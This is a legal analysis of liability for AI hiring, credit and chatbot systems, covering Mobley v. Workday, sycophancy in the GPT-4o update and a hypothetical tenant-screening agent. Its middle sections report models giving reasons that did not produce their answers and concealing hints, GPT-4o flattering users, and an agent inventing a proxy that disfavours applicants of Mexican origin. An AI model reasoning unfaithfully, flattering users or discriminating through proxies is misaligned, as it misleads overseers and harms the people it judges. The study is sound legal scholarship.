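The iTutorGroup applicant who changed only her date of birth ran the simplest test, which anyone can run without access to the software. It works best on a written rule. Suppose an application fails at age 56 and passes at 54. The cause could be a written age limit, or a score that falls with age and happened to cross the pass mark. The applicant can tell which by improving the application. If a better degree gets the 56-year-old through, the software is probably adding up a score, but if no improvement helps, a fixed rule is more likely. She still won't know whether the vendor wrote the rule or the customer picked it from a menu. Changing the date of birth may also miss a learned proxy completely, because a model that infers age from a graduation year may not respond to the new date.

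An expert with access to the system can test whether a rule or setting caused the result by switching it off and running the same applications again. A learned model is harder to test this way because something still has to score the applicants. The outcome of the test depends on what the expert replaces the model with, such as an older scorecard or the same model retrained without the suspect inputs.

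An expert can also rerun old applications through the archived model, which tests it on thousands of real applicants instead of a few invented ones. But this reproduces only the software's output. If recruiters often overruled the software, the rerun will misstate who lost a job because of it.

A claimant without access to the system can compare the vendor's customers. If employers with a feature turned on reject older applicants more often than employers without it, the feature may be the cause. However, employers choose their features, and those that turn on automatic ranking may be the ones with the most applicants per job, who would reject more people anyway. Comparing one employer's results before and after it changed a setting is better, but this requires the configuration log.

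In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim as a group, although she expected results to vary. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* quotes her reasoning that the tool might affect some employers' applicants more than others, or not at all, and that statistics could still prove a net effect. She left for later the question of whether employers, rather than Workday, had caused any disparity. An employer and Workday can also cause a disparity together.

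### A ten-point gap

Suppose an employer uses a vendor's product to screen 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 aged 40 or over. An applicant needs 60 points to pass. The employer has turned on a setting that deducts 5 points if the applicant's latest qualification is more than 15 years old. The vendor's model, which learned from the CVs of a young workforce, also scores older applicants 10 points lower than equally skilled younger ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every older applicant loses both amounts and no younger applicant loses either. The product passes 400 of the younger applicants and 300 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points.

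An expert now runs the same applications in all four combinations. To remove the model's deduction, she retrains the model without the inputs that reveal age.

| Deductions in use | Older applicants who pass | Gap | Older rate divided by younger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 (40%) | 0 points | 1.00 |
| Setting only | 380 (38%) | 2 points | 0.95 |
| Model only | 360 (36%) | 4 points | 0.90 |
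| Both | 300 (30%) | 10 points | 0.75 |

If she starts with neither deduction and adds each one separately, she explains only 2 + 4 = 6 of the 10 points. If she starts with both and removes each one separately, she explains 6 + 8 = 14 points, which is too many. Removing the setting reduces the gap from 10 points to 4, so the setting appears to account for 6. Removing the model's deduction reduces the gap from 10 to 2, so the model appears to account for 8.

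The reason is clear from the scores of the 100 older applicants who lost their places.

| Points before deductions | Applicants | After losing 5 | After losing 10 | After losing 15 | Cause of the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 20 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Either deduction was enough |
| 65–69 | 20 | Pass | Fail | Fail | The model's deduction |
| 70–74 | 60 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Both deductions were necessary |

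Sixty people failed only because both deductions applied to them. They would have passed if either one had been removed, so the expert counts them twice when she removes the deductions one at a time and not at all when she adds them one at a time. The twenty people with the lowest scores would have failed with either deduction alone, so removing just one would not have changed their result.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, makes the contributions add up to the total by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. The setting contributes 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 4. The model contributes 4 or 8, an average of 6. These averages add up to 10 only because the formula equally divides the 4 points that arise when both parts are present, and no fact about the software requires an equal split. The employer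 could still truthfully tell a court that its setting alone disadvantages older applicants by 2 points, and the vendor could say that its model alone disadvantages them by 4.

Either company could also have tested its own part and found nothing alarming, because ratios of 0.95 and 0.90 both pass the four-fifths guideline and only the combination fails it. A vendor that tested its model with this setting off would miss most of the problem.

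The rejected applicants may not need to separate the effects of each part of the system, because they can challenge the total score as the employer used it. A judge does need to separate them when the law makes the vendor and the customer share liability, as Colorado's new statute will. Because that statute divides liability by fault, the judge could ask which company was in a position to notice the combination. In this example it was probably the employer, which had the results, unless the vendor knew that many customers used the setting.

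### The vendor has the model and its customers have the outcomes

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have been trying since 2025 to get the material needed for tests like these. That year they asked for data showing which group each person in Workday's bias evaluations belonged to. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the magistrate judge accepted this in a discovery order.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on two larger requests on May 29, 2026, and mostly sided with Workday. In the first, the plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results from Workday's bias testing of Candidate Skills Match. They argued that engineering work does not become secret just because a lawyer supervised it. Attorney-client privilege normally protects what clients and lawyers tell each other,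 but not the underlying facts.

Beeler held that all three were privileged. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that she relied on an earlier decision about statistical evidence. Under that decision, raw data are not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday had shown that its lawyers selected the data to give legal advice and that it had not sent the results to any regulator. The plaintiffs replied that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler thought that merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not give up the privilege. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, warns that a company that relies on good test results in court puts the privilege at risk.

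The second request was for the applicant data of Workday's customers. In an American lawsuit, a party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Under Workday's standard contract, customers own their data and can go to court to stop Workday from disclosing it. According to Favro in *AI Governance*, Beeler concluded that Workday did not control the data because it had no right to obtain it on demand. Meanwhile, some employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday.

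Judge Lin called Beeler's decision "well-reasoned" on June 24, but she wanted another look at whether Workday possessed the data just by having them on its servers. Strydom reports that in July the court decided Workday did not possess the data, because they are in separate, password-protected accounts that its contracts forbid it to access freely.

Each ruling is defensible. Companies would test less if they had to give every result to their opponents, and a firm that stores other people's files should not be free to open them. But the plaintiffs need both the model and the outcomes, and together the rulings leave the model with the vendor and the outcomes with its customers. Favro notes that Beeler thought the bias tests had "probative value", even if they were not the best evidence, which would have been the applicant data she also refused to order.

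The effect may already be visible in Workday's November filings. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues in them that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. Lin has not ruled on this.

Beeler did order Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports and its filings with the federal office that monitors government contractors. EEO-1 reports count a company's employees by job category, race and sex. Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, so the reports and filings could show what it knew about disparities by race or sex. But EEO-1 reports don't record age or include applicants the software rejected.

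The plaintiffs can still pursue the employers one at a time. The law firm CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that the contract terms that protected Workday may leave them to produce the data under subpoena, and that a court may infer a disparate impact if they failed to keep the necessary records. Such an inference helps a claimant more against the employer that lost its records than against the vendor. The EU's new product-liability rules, which a later section covers, also let courts draw inferences when a defendant withholds evidence. In a case like Mobley's, a judge could instead have an expert run the archived model inside each customer's account and export only the totals. No applications would have to be moved, but the employers would have to cooperate and someone would still have to determine the applicants' ages.

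### A €10 phone contract in Austria

European data protection law gives a refused customer a right to some of what the vendor knows. An Austrian mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria when it refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also disclosed a score that showed very good credit and so could hardly explain the refusal.

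An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the General Data Protection Regulation requires. The Vienna authorities declined to enforce the decision because they thought the company had disclosed enough. An expert for the court that heard CK's appeal wanted the company to hand over her data, the formula and her value for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the company's account was true.

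The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a customer had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

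Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the details were a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides by weighing the secret against the customer's rights. Member states may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did.

This goes further than the American rules on refusal notices, which require only that the factors be named. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible account that doesn't match the decision. But the explanation covers only CK's own case. Dun & Bradstreet might tell her that she would have got the contract if she had lived at a different address. Like an American refusal notice, that would not reveal whether the address was a proxy, and the judgment leaves the authority or court to decide how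 much of other people's data she may see. The judgment also doesn't deal with legal privilege, which was Workday's ground for keeping its tests secret.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Vendors often explain a learned model with software that gives each input a share of the score. Many of these tools use Shapley values, which divide the effects of interactions among the inputs by convention, as in the ten-point example. They also explain one person's score, not the difference between two groups. An investigator can use the shares to decide which inputs to change or remove, but rerunning the model with those changes gives much better evidence.

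Many language models now produce a chain of thought, a text of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. If an employer saved this text when a model screened an applicant, it would be a mistake to read it without checking as the notes of a recruiter thinking aloud, even though it looks like them.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what led to its answer. In some experiments, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually gave the hinted answer, even when they would otherwise have chosen a different one, and wrote out reasoning that led to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, researchers gave a model the hint that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, then examined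 its internal workings. They found that the model had worked backwards from the 4 and invented the intermediate steps.

Some mismatches are less serious. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, a model described carrying digits as a schoolchild would, although it had partly used a shortcut resembling a lookup table. Barez and colleagues consider such an explanation incomplete but still useful once someone has checked it. They consider the explanation in the hidden-hint case actively misleading because the stated reasons did not produce the answer. A model that rejects an older applicant and cites her lack of sales experience may also be giving a reason that did not produce its decision.

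These figures come from models released in early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of twelve open-weight models, which found that their reasoning was faithful between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time and that training method mattered more than model size. It also cites a finding that a standard training method, which rewards only correct answers, made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing accuracy. Models trained to reason at length do better than others but remain "far from perfect", according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). An expert who wants to rely on a model's stated reasons therefore has to test that model on the task in question.

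*Position* (2026) describes a test in which the tester changes the factors listed as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. In the hiring example, the tester adds five years of sales experience to the CV. If the model still rejects it, the stated reason was false or incomplete. The tester can then restore the original CV and change only the graduation year to see whether that changes the decision.

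Stated reasons are better evidence against the company that used the model than for it. If the saved text includes "she graduated in 1989 and may retire soon", an investigator has a specific suspicion to test, and the employer had a warning in its own files. If the text never mentions age, that proves very little. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model can appear faithful while leaving out key factors. Reasons requested months later are even weaker evidence, because the model has no memory of the decision and can only write a new explanation.

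A lender that copies a model's stated reasons into its refusal letters could have the same problem. A letter citing income and debts would not satisfy Regulation B if the applicant's school had caused the refusal.

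## Systems with written instructions and learned behaviour

A company can instruct a language model in plain English not to consider age, and the model can still mark down an applicant for having graduated in 1989. The model's behaviour depends on its training as well as its written instructions.

### What people write and what training adds

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns facts, languages and associations, such as which names are common in which groups. Then people or other software rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The developer chooses the text, the instructions for the raters and how much each rating counts, but nobody writes down the behaviour that results.

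| Written part | Usual author | What makes it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec | The developer | Training that rewards answers in line with the rules |
| System prompt: standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | The vendor of a product built on the model | The model's learned habit of following instructions |
| The request itself | The customer or user | The same learned habit |
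| Tool permissions, such as access to email or bank records | The vendor or the customer | Ordinary code that blocks everything else |

Only the tool permissions work like the birth-date filter that the EEOC alleged in the iTutorGroup case. An AI agent that has no access to bank statements can't read them. An agent that has access but is told to ignore them probably will, though the instruction can fail, as it did in the CV experiments where telling models to disregard names made little difference. A system prompt is therefore good evidence of what its author wanted but much weaker evidence of what the model did.

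Written instructions can also give a model an aim and let the model choose how to pursue it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with a system prompt that told it to make the user say "banana" but gave it no hints to use. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested an apple, it praised the apple and kept hinting.

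### A rule against flattery and a reward for it

In April 2025 the learned behaviour of a ChatGPT model publicly diverged from OpenAI's written instructions. The company's Model Spec instructed its models not to be sycophantic, which means flattering users or agreeing with them merely to please them. On April 25 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive ones. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The Florida Attorney General (2026) later quoted this admission in a lawsuit against the company.

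OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user announces that he will spend his savings on a shop selling tap water, and the model's reward for a reply is

total = main score + w × chance of a thumbs-up

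A frank reply has a main score of 0.8 and a 30% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering one has a main score of 0.5 and a 90% chance. Each reply's total is its main score plus w times its chance of a thumbs-up. With w at 0.2, the frank reply scores higher, 0.86 to 0.68. With w at 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.4 to 1.1, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the rule against it hasn't changed. The two totals are equal at w = 0.5.

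OpenAI's staff wrote the rule and also chose the rewards, so the company's documents support two different accounts of what it wanted. OpenAI also had some warning before the launch, because a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, users in a trial liked the update, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

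### The developer's aim during training

Some legal claims require intent, and a court could look for it in the people who trained the model. It could start from *Quoine*, the Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades, in which the judges examined what the programmer knew and wanted when he wrote the code. A court taking that approach to GPT-4o would ask whether OpenAI's staff knew or should have known that their rewards would produce flattery, and whether they meant to profit from it.

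The best argument for this approach is that a developer doesn't have to foresee a particular conversation, just as the programmer in *Quoine* didn't have to foresee the details of a mistake. If a company rewarded long conversations because it hoped lonely people would become dependent on its chatbot, it would intend that dependence, even though training produced the words that caused it.

Most learned behaviour has no programmer who specified it. In *Quoine*, the programmer had typed the price himself. The law firm Kingsley Napley thought the case might have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes the trial judge, who limited his rule to "deterministic computer programs", which always give the same output for the same input.

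*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* draws the same distinction and puts trained systems on the other side. But determinism is the wrong test, because the lender's model in the earlier example always gives the same applicant the same score, even though nobody decided to count her school against her. *Quoine* was easy because a person had chosen the number. Looking for the developer's aim works when someone wanted the behaviour, but it protects a developer who never thought about it.

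### What the company knows once it sees the behaviour

A court can also look at what the company learned later, as the appeal judges in *Quoine* were willing to do. This matters more for a trained model, because its maker may not see how it behaves until people use it. OpenAI withdrew its update within days. If it had kept the update for six months because people were using ChatGPT more, a judge could reasonably infer that it had come to want the flattery. Ignoring complaints would not have protected it either, at least in Singapore, where the Court of Appeal treats "shutting one's eyes to the obvious" as actual knowledge.

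A company with enough users knows that something will go wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in 10 million leads to serious harm. Its maker can be practically certain that somebody will be hurt today. American tort law often treats a person who is substantially certain of causing harm as having intended it, but its leading restatement limits this rule to cases where the harm will fall on a particular victim or a small group of possible victims. Without that limit, every large carmaker would be treated as intending the deaths of some of its customers.

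Florida's complaint has this problem. The state alleges that OpenAI has known since 2023 that ChatGPT could advise people on committing crimes, because the company wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that unsafe requests might have that result. This shows that OpenAI knew of a general weakness, and regulators want companies to publish such weaknesses. An internal message about one user's account, or about a defect introduced by a named update, would be much better evidence. Even specific knowledge isn't enough for an American discrimination claim under *Feeney*.

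### Intent attributed to the system

Other scholars look for intent in the system's own behaviour. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes one reason, a gap in criminal law. A person who knowingly helps someone commit a crime is usually guilty as an accessory, but only if there was a crime. Software is not a legal person and can't commit a crime, so its owner can't be its accessory. The gap will matter more as AI agents become able to do more things that would be illegal if a person did them. Because of these growing capabilities, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agents to obey the law.

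Ashton takes his definitions from criminal law. A person directly intends what he aims at, even if it is unlikely to happen, as when an assassin hits someone from a great distance. A person obliquely intends a side effect he knows is virtually certain. The standard example is a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money without wanting to kill the passengers. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm mostly as a side effect, so he thinks oblique intent is the more important kind. He argues that an algorithm's intent would be useful evidence about its owner, but does not claim that it is automatically the owner's intent.

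Ward and colleagues propose a test of intent that an outsider can run. A person intends an outcome if he would no longer have a reason to act were that outcome certain anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

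The researchers tried this on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him to seek help. The method is attractive because it requires no theory of machine consciousness and no access to the model's internal workings.

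*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts use a list of factors to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker summarises the paper's view as being that attributing intent "can operate without status". A court would still need a separate rule to decide whether the developer, the vendor or the user is liable for the conduct.

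The results can depend heavily on wording, though. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily.

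A more basic objection is that both definitions concern the results an agent aims at, while a discrimination claim concerns the ground on which it chose between people. A model that refuses women loans because it predicts they will default more often is aiming at repayment, and it might lend to all of them if somebody guaranteed the loans. On Ward's test, it doesn't intend to exclude women. Yet a lender who did this would be treating women worse because of their sex, as the pension plan did in *Manhart*.

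### Standards that need no intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law largely stop looking for intent. They would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a person to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, they would instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. Where the law already sets a higher standard, such as a financial adviser's duty to put clients first, they would hold a company that uses software for the job to the same standard.

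Ayres and Balkin's best argument is about why the law considers a defendant's state of mind at all. A politician suing a newspaper for defamation in America has to prove that the newspaper knew its story was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened. So if a language model invents a list of crimes for a real person, Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. The developer, the company that fine-tunes the model and the company that offers it to the public would each owe a duty suited to its role.

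Fear of liability can still affect what companies let their programs say. A developer worried about defamation might have its model refuse to discuss politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests don't normally give a speaker more protection. That is true, but users would still lose those discussions. However, reasonable care is not an especially harsh standard. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case that Ayres and Balkin mention, partly because the radio host who sued had not shown that the company was negligent.

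The presumption about foreseeable consequences would greatly change discrimination law. Any foreseeable disparity would count as intended, a position the Supreme Court rejected in *Feeney*. An employer would also face a stricter rule for using software than for using a recruiter who hid their prejudice. The stricter rule may be justified, since hundreds of companies can use one model to reject applicants, but a legislature would have to adopt it. The proposal would change the law much less for physical injury and bad advice, where negligence is already the usual test.

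### Rules against blaming the AI

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which required customers to apply before the flight, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

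Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue and careless, and that he relied on it and lost money. The tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another (Mondaq, *It was my chatbot not me*). It also thought that Air Canada was in effect calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*), and called this a "remarkable submission".

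The airline had not explained what kind of software the chatbot was. It might have used a written script with an outdated answer or a language model that generated a false one, and the tribunal didn't need to know which. The tribunal's decision is final, but it is a small-claims body. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) wondered whether the airline would have fought harder over a larger sum.

California has since barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban comes from AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The bill's author pointed to chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy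 Krell.

The ban is mostly preventive. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant that had won with this argument, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it. Two industry groups worried that the bill would also keep out evidence about causation and foreseeability. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants could still present such evidence (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). Defendants can also show that somebody else was partly at fault.

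A developer can't defend itself by saying that its model acted on its own, but these exceptions let it make much of the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. That argument depends on evidence about the developer, such as which tests it ran, whereas an autonomy defence would have depended only on the nature of the software. AB 316 also doesn't change what the claimant must prove. If a statute requires intent, a company can still deny having it, because doing so disputes part of the claim rather than raising a defence.

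Utah's rule is older and covers less. Since 2024, a business accused of violating the state's main consumer-protection statutes has not been able to defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". The rule is now in the Utah Code's chapter on *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It applies only to systems that simulate human conversation, so it would cover Air Canada's chatbot if that was a language model, but not a credit-scoring model. A business can still argue that the statement was true or that the statute did not apply.

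The Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026) added a similar rule for libel and slander in May 2026. It limits publishers' liability to actual damages if they remove AI-generated material within ten days of a complaint. In criminal cases, *Utah § 76-2-107* (2024) allows a conviction if someone commits an offence with the help of generative AI, or "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" the AI to commit it. The second part seems not to cover a person who had no idea what the AI would do.

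### Chatbots as defective products

In product liability, a claimant who alleges a design defect usually must show that the product's risks outweighed its benefits and that a reasonable alternative existed. In a failure-to-warn claim, she must show that the maker didn't disclose a risk it knew or should have known about, and that a warning would have made a difference.

Courts have only begun to apply these rules to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective. Kentucky sued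 the company the same year. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first action by a state against an AI chatbot.

OpenAI faces many more suits. Jacob Irwin alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had found a way to travel faster than light, and that he then spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and sold it without any warning. The organisation's complaint for another user, Allan Brooks, makes the same claim. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update suggests that the sycophancy in that version was accidental. But a design-defect claim doesn't require a deliberate choice, so Irwin could win even if he is wrong about OpenAI's motives.

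In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit's ten counts include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and consumer-protection claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's launch in 2024 to beat Google by a day, and tested it for one week instead of the months it needed. Some of the alleged defects, such as the lack of an adequate age check, are features that people chose or left out, while the flattery came from training.

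A missing age check will be easier to prove as a defect than flattery, since anyone can see that it is missing and describe the alternative. For flattery, the alternative could be another version of the model. An expert could take the conversation up to the point where it turned dangerous and have each version continue it 1,000 times. If the version the user had encourages his delusion 400 times and the version from a month earlier does so 20 times, that is good evidence that the update caused the problem and that OpenAI had a safer version. If both do so 400 times, the plaintiff needs a different alternative.

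On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. The suits rely on consumer-protection law (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it. The states share the argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

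OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for teenagers, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. No court has ruled on the allegations. The deception claims may be the easiest to prove, because they depend partly on what OpenAI's staff told the public about safety. A state can compare those statements with what ChatGPT did without explaining how training produced that behaviour.

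### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It doesn't cover free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from software, an update or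 a missing safety update within its control. An update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 would fall within this exception.

The directive also addresses the problem of needing evidence that other companies hold, which the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have faced. A claimant who presents enough to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she has to prove is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

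Someone in Irwin's position could use these rules, because the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A rejected tenant or job applicant could not, because under the preamble neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough by itself for liability. The EU has made it easier to sue over an AI system that injures someone, but claims over unfair refusals still depend on discrimination and data protection law.

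### An AI agent told to find reliable tenants

Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a vendor, which uses it to build an AI agent for landlords. In the system prompt, the vendor tells the agent to obey fair-housing law and never consider national origin. The agent can read applications, bank statements and the landlord's records of past tenants. A landlord in California types "find reliable tenants" and lets the agent send refusals automatically.

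The agent reviews the records of 40 past tenants. Eight regularly sent money abroad, and three of those eight paid rent late at least once, compared with four of the other 32. The agent saves a note to itself, "regular transfers abroad suggest late payment", and uses it on 200 new applicants.

| Applicants | Shortlisted, with transfers abroad | Shortlisted, without them | All shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
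| Of Mexican origin | 6 of 60 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Others | 2 of 20 | 50 of 100 | 52 of 120 (43%) |

The note looks like a written rule, but no person wrote it or chose it as a setting, and training did not give transfers a fixed weight. The model had learned to look for useful patterns, the landlord gave it an aim, and the vendor supplied the bank statements.

The pattern is weak. Even if transfers had nothing to do with late payment, three or more of the seven late payers would be among those eight tenants by chance about one time in eight. An agent that checked twenty unrelated features would probably find at least one pattern this strong.

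The landlord is the most exposed to liability. Applicants of Mexican origin were less than half as likely to reach the shortlist, and the landlord would have to justify this with the payment records of eight people. If a human letting agent had invented the same test, the landlord would normally be liable, because the Supreme Court has held that the ordinary rules on responsibility for legal agents apply under the Fair Housing Act. Software is not a legal agent, but a landlord who gives it the same task should not have less responsibility.

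The vendor is in a worse position than CoreLogic was. CoreLogic won because its customer had decided which records mattered, whereas this landlord chose only an aim that every landlord shares. The criterion came from the vendor's product, and nobody exercised judgement between the agent's ranking and the refusal. The vendor's instruction about national origin is a good defence against a claim of intentional discrimination, but not against a claim about discriminatory effects, and it shows that the vendor saw the risk.

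The developer is furthest from the refusal. It didn't choose the bank statements and may never have heard of this landlord, so a housing claim against it would probably fail for lack of proximate cause. A negligence claim would be difficult too, because American courts rarely allow one for purely financial loss. Ayres and Balkin would give the developer a duty suited to its role, perhaps to test whether its model learns proxies and to warn vendors if it does.

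| Company | What it could argue under AB 316 | Evidence that would hurt it most |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It could not foresee that a vendor would supply bank statements | Earlier reports from vendors of similar proxies |
| Vendor | The landlord turned on automatic refusals | A test showing that the agent ignored the system prompt |
| Landlord | The vendor supplied an agent with a hidden flaw | A record that it had read the note and left it in place |

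None of the three could argue that the agent did it autonomously, because between them they developed, modified and used the agent. But they could blame one another, and an applicant might need all three sets of records to respond.

An investigator could then test why the agent refused people. She might first add a guarantor to an application, so that the landlord is certain to get the rent. If the agent now shortlists the applicant, it was probably aiming for reliable payment, as the landlord had asked. Next she could restore the original application and change only the destination of the transfers, from Mexico to Ohio, keeping the amounts the same. If the applicant now gets through, the foreign destination had counted against him rather than the money leaving his account, and a foreign destination is much closer to national origin. A vendor or landlord that saw this result and kept the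 note would struggle to explain how the note still related to paying the rent.
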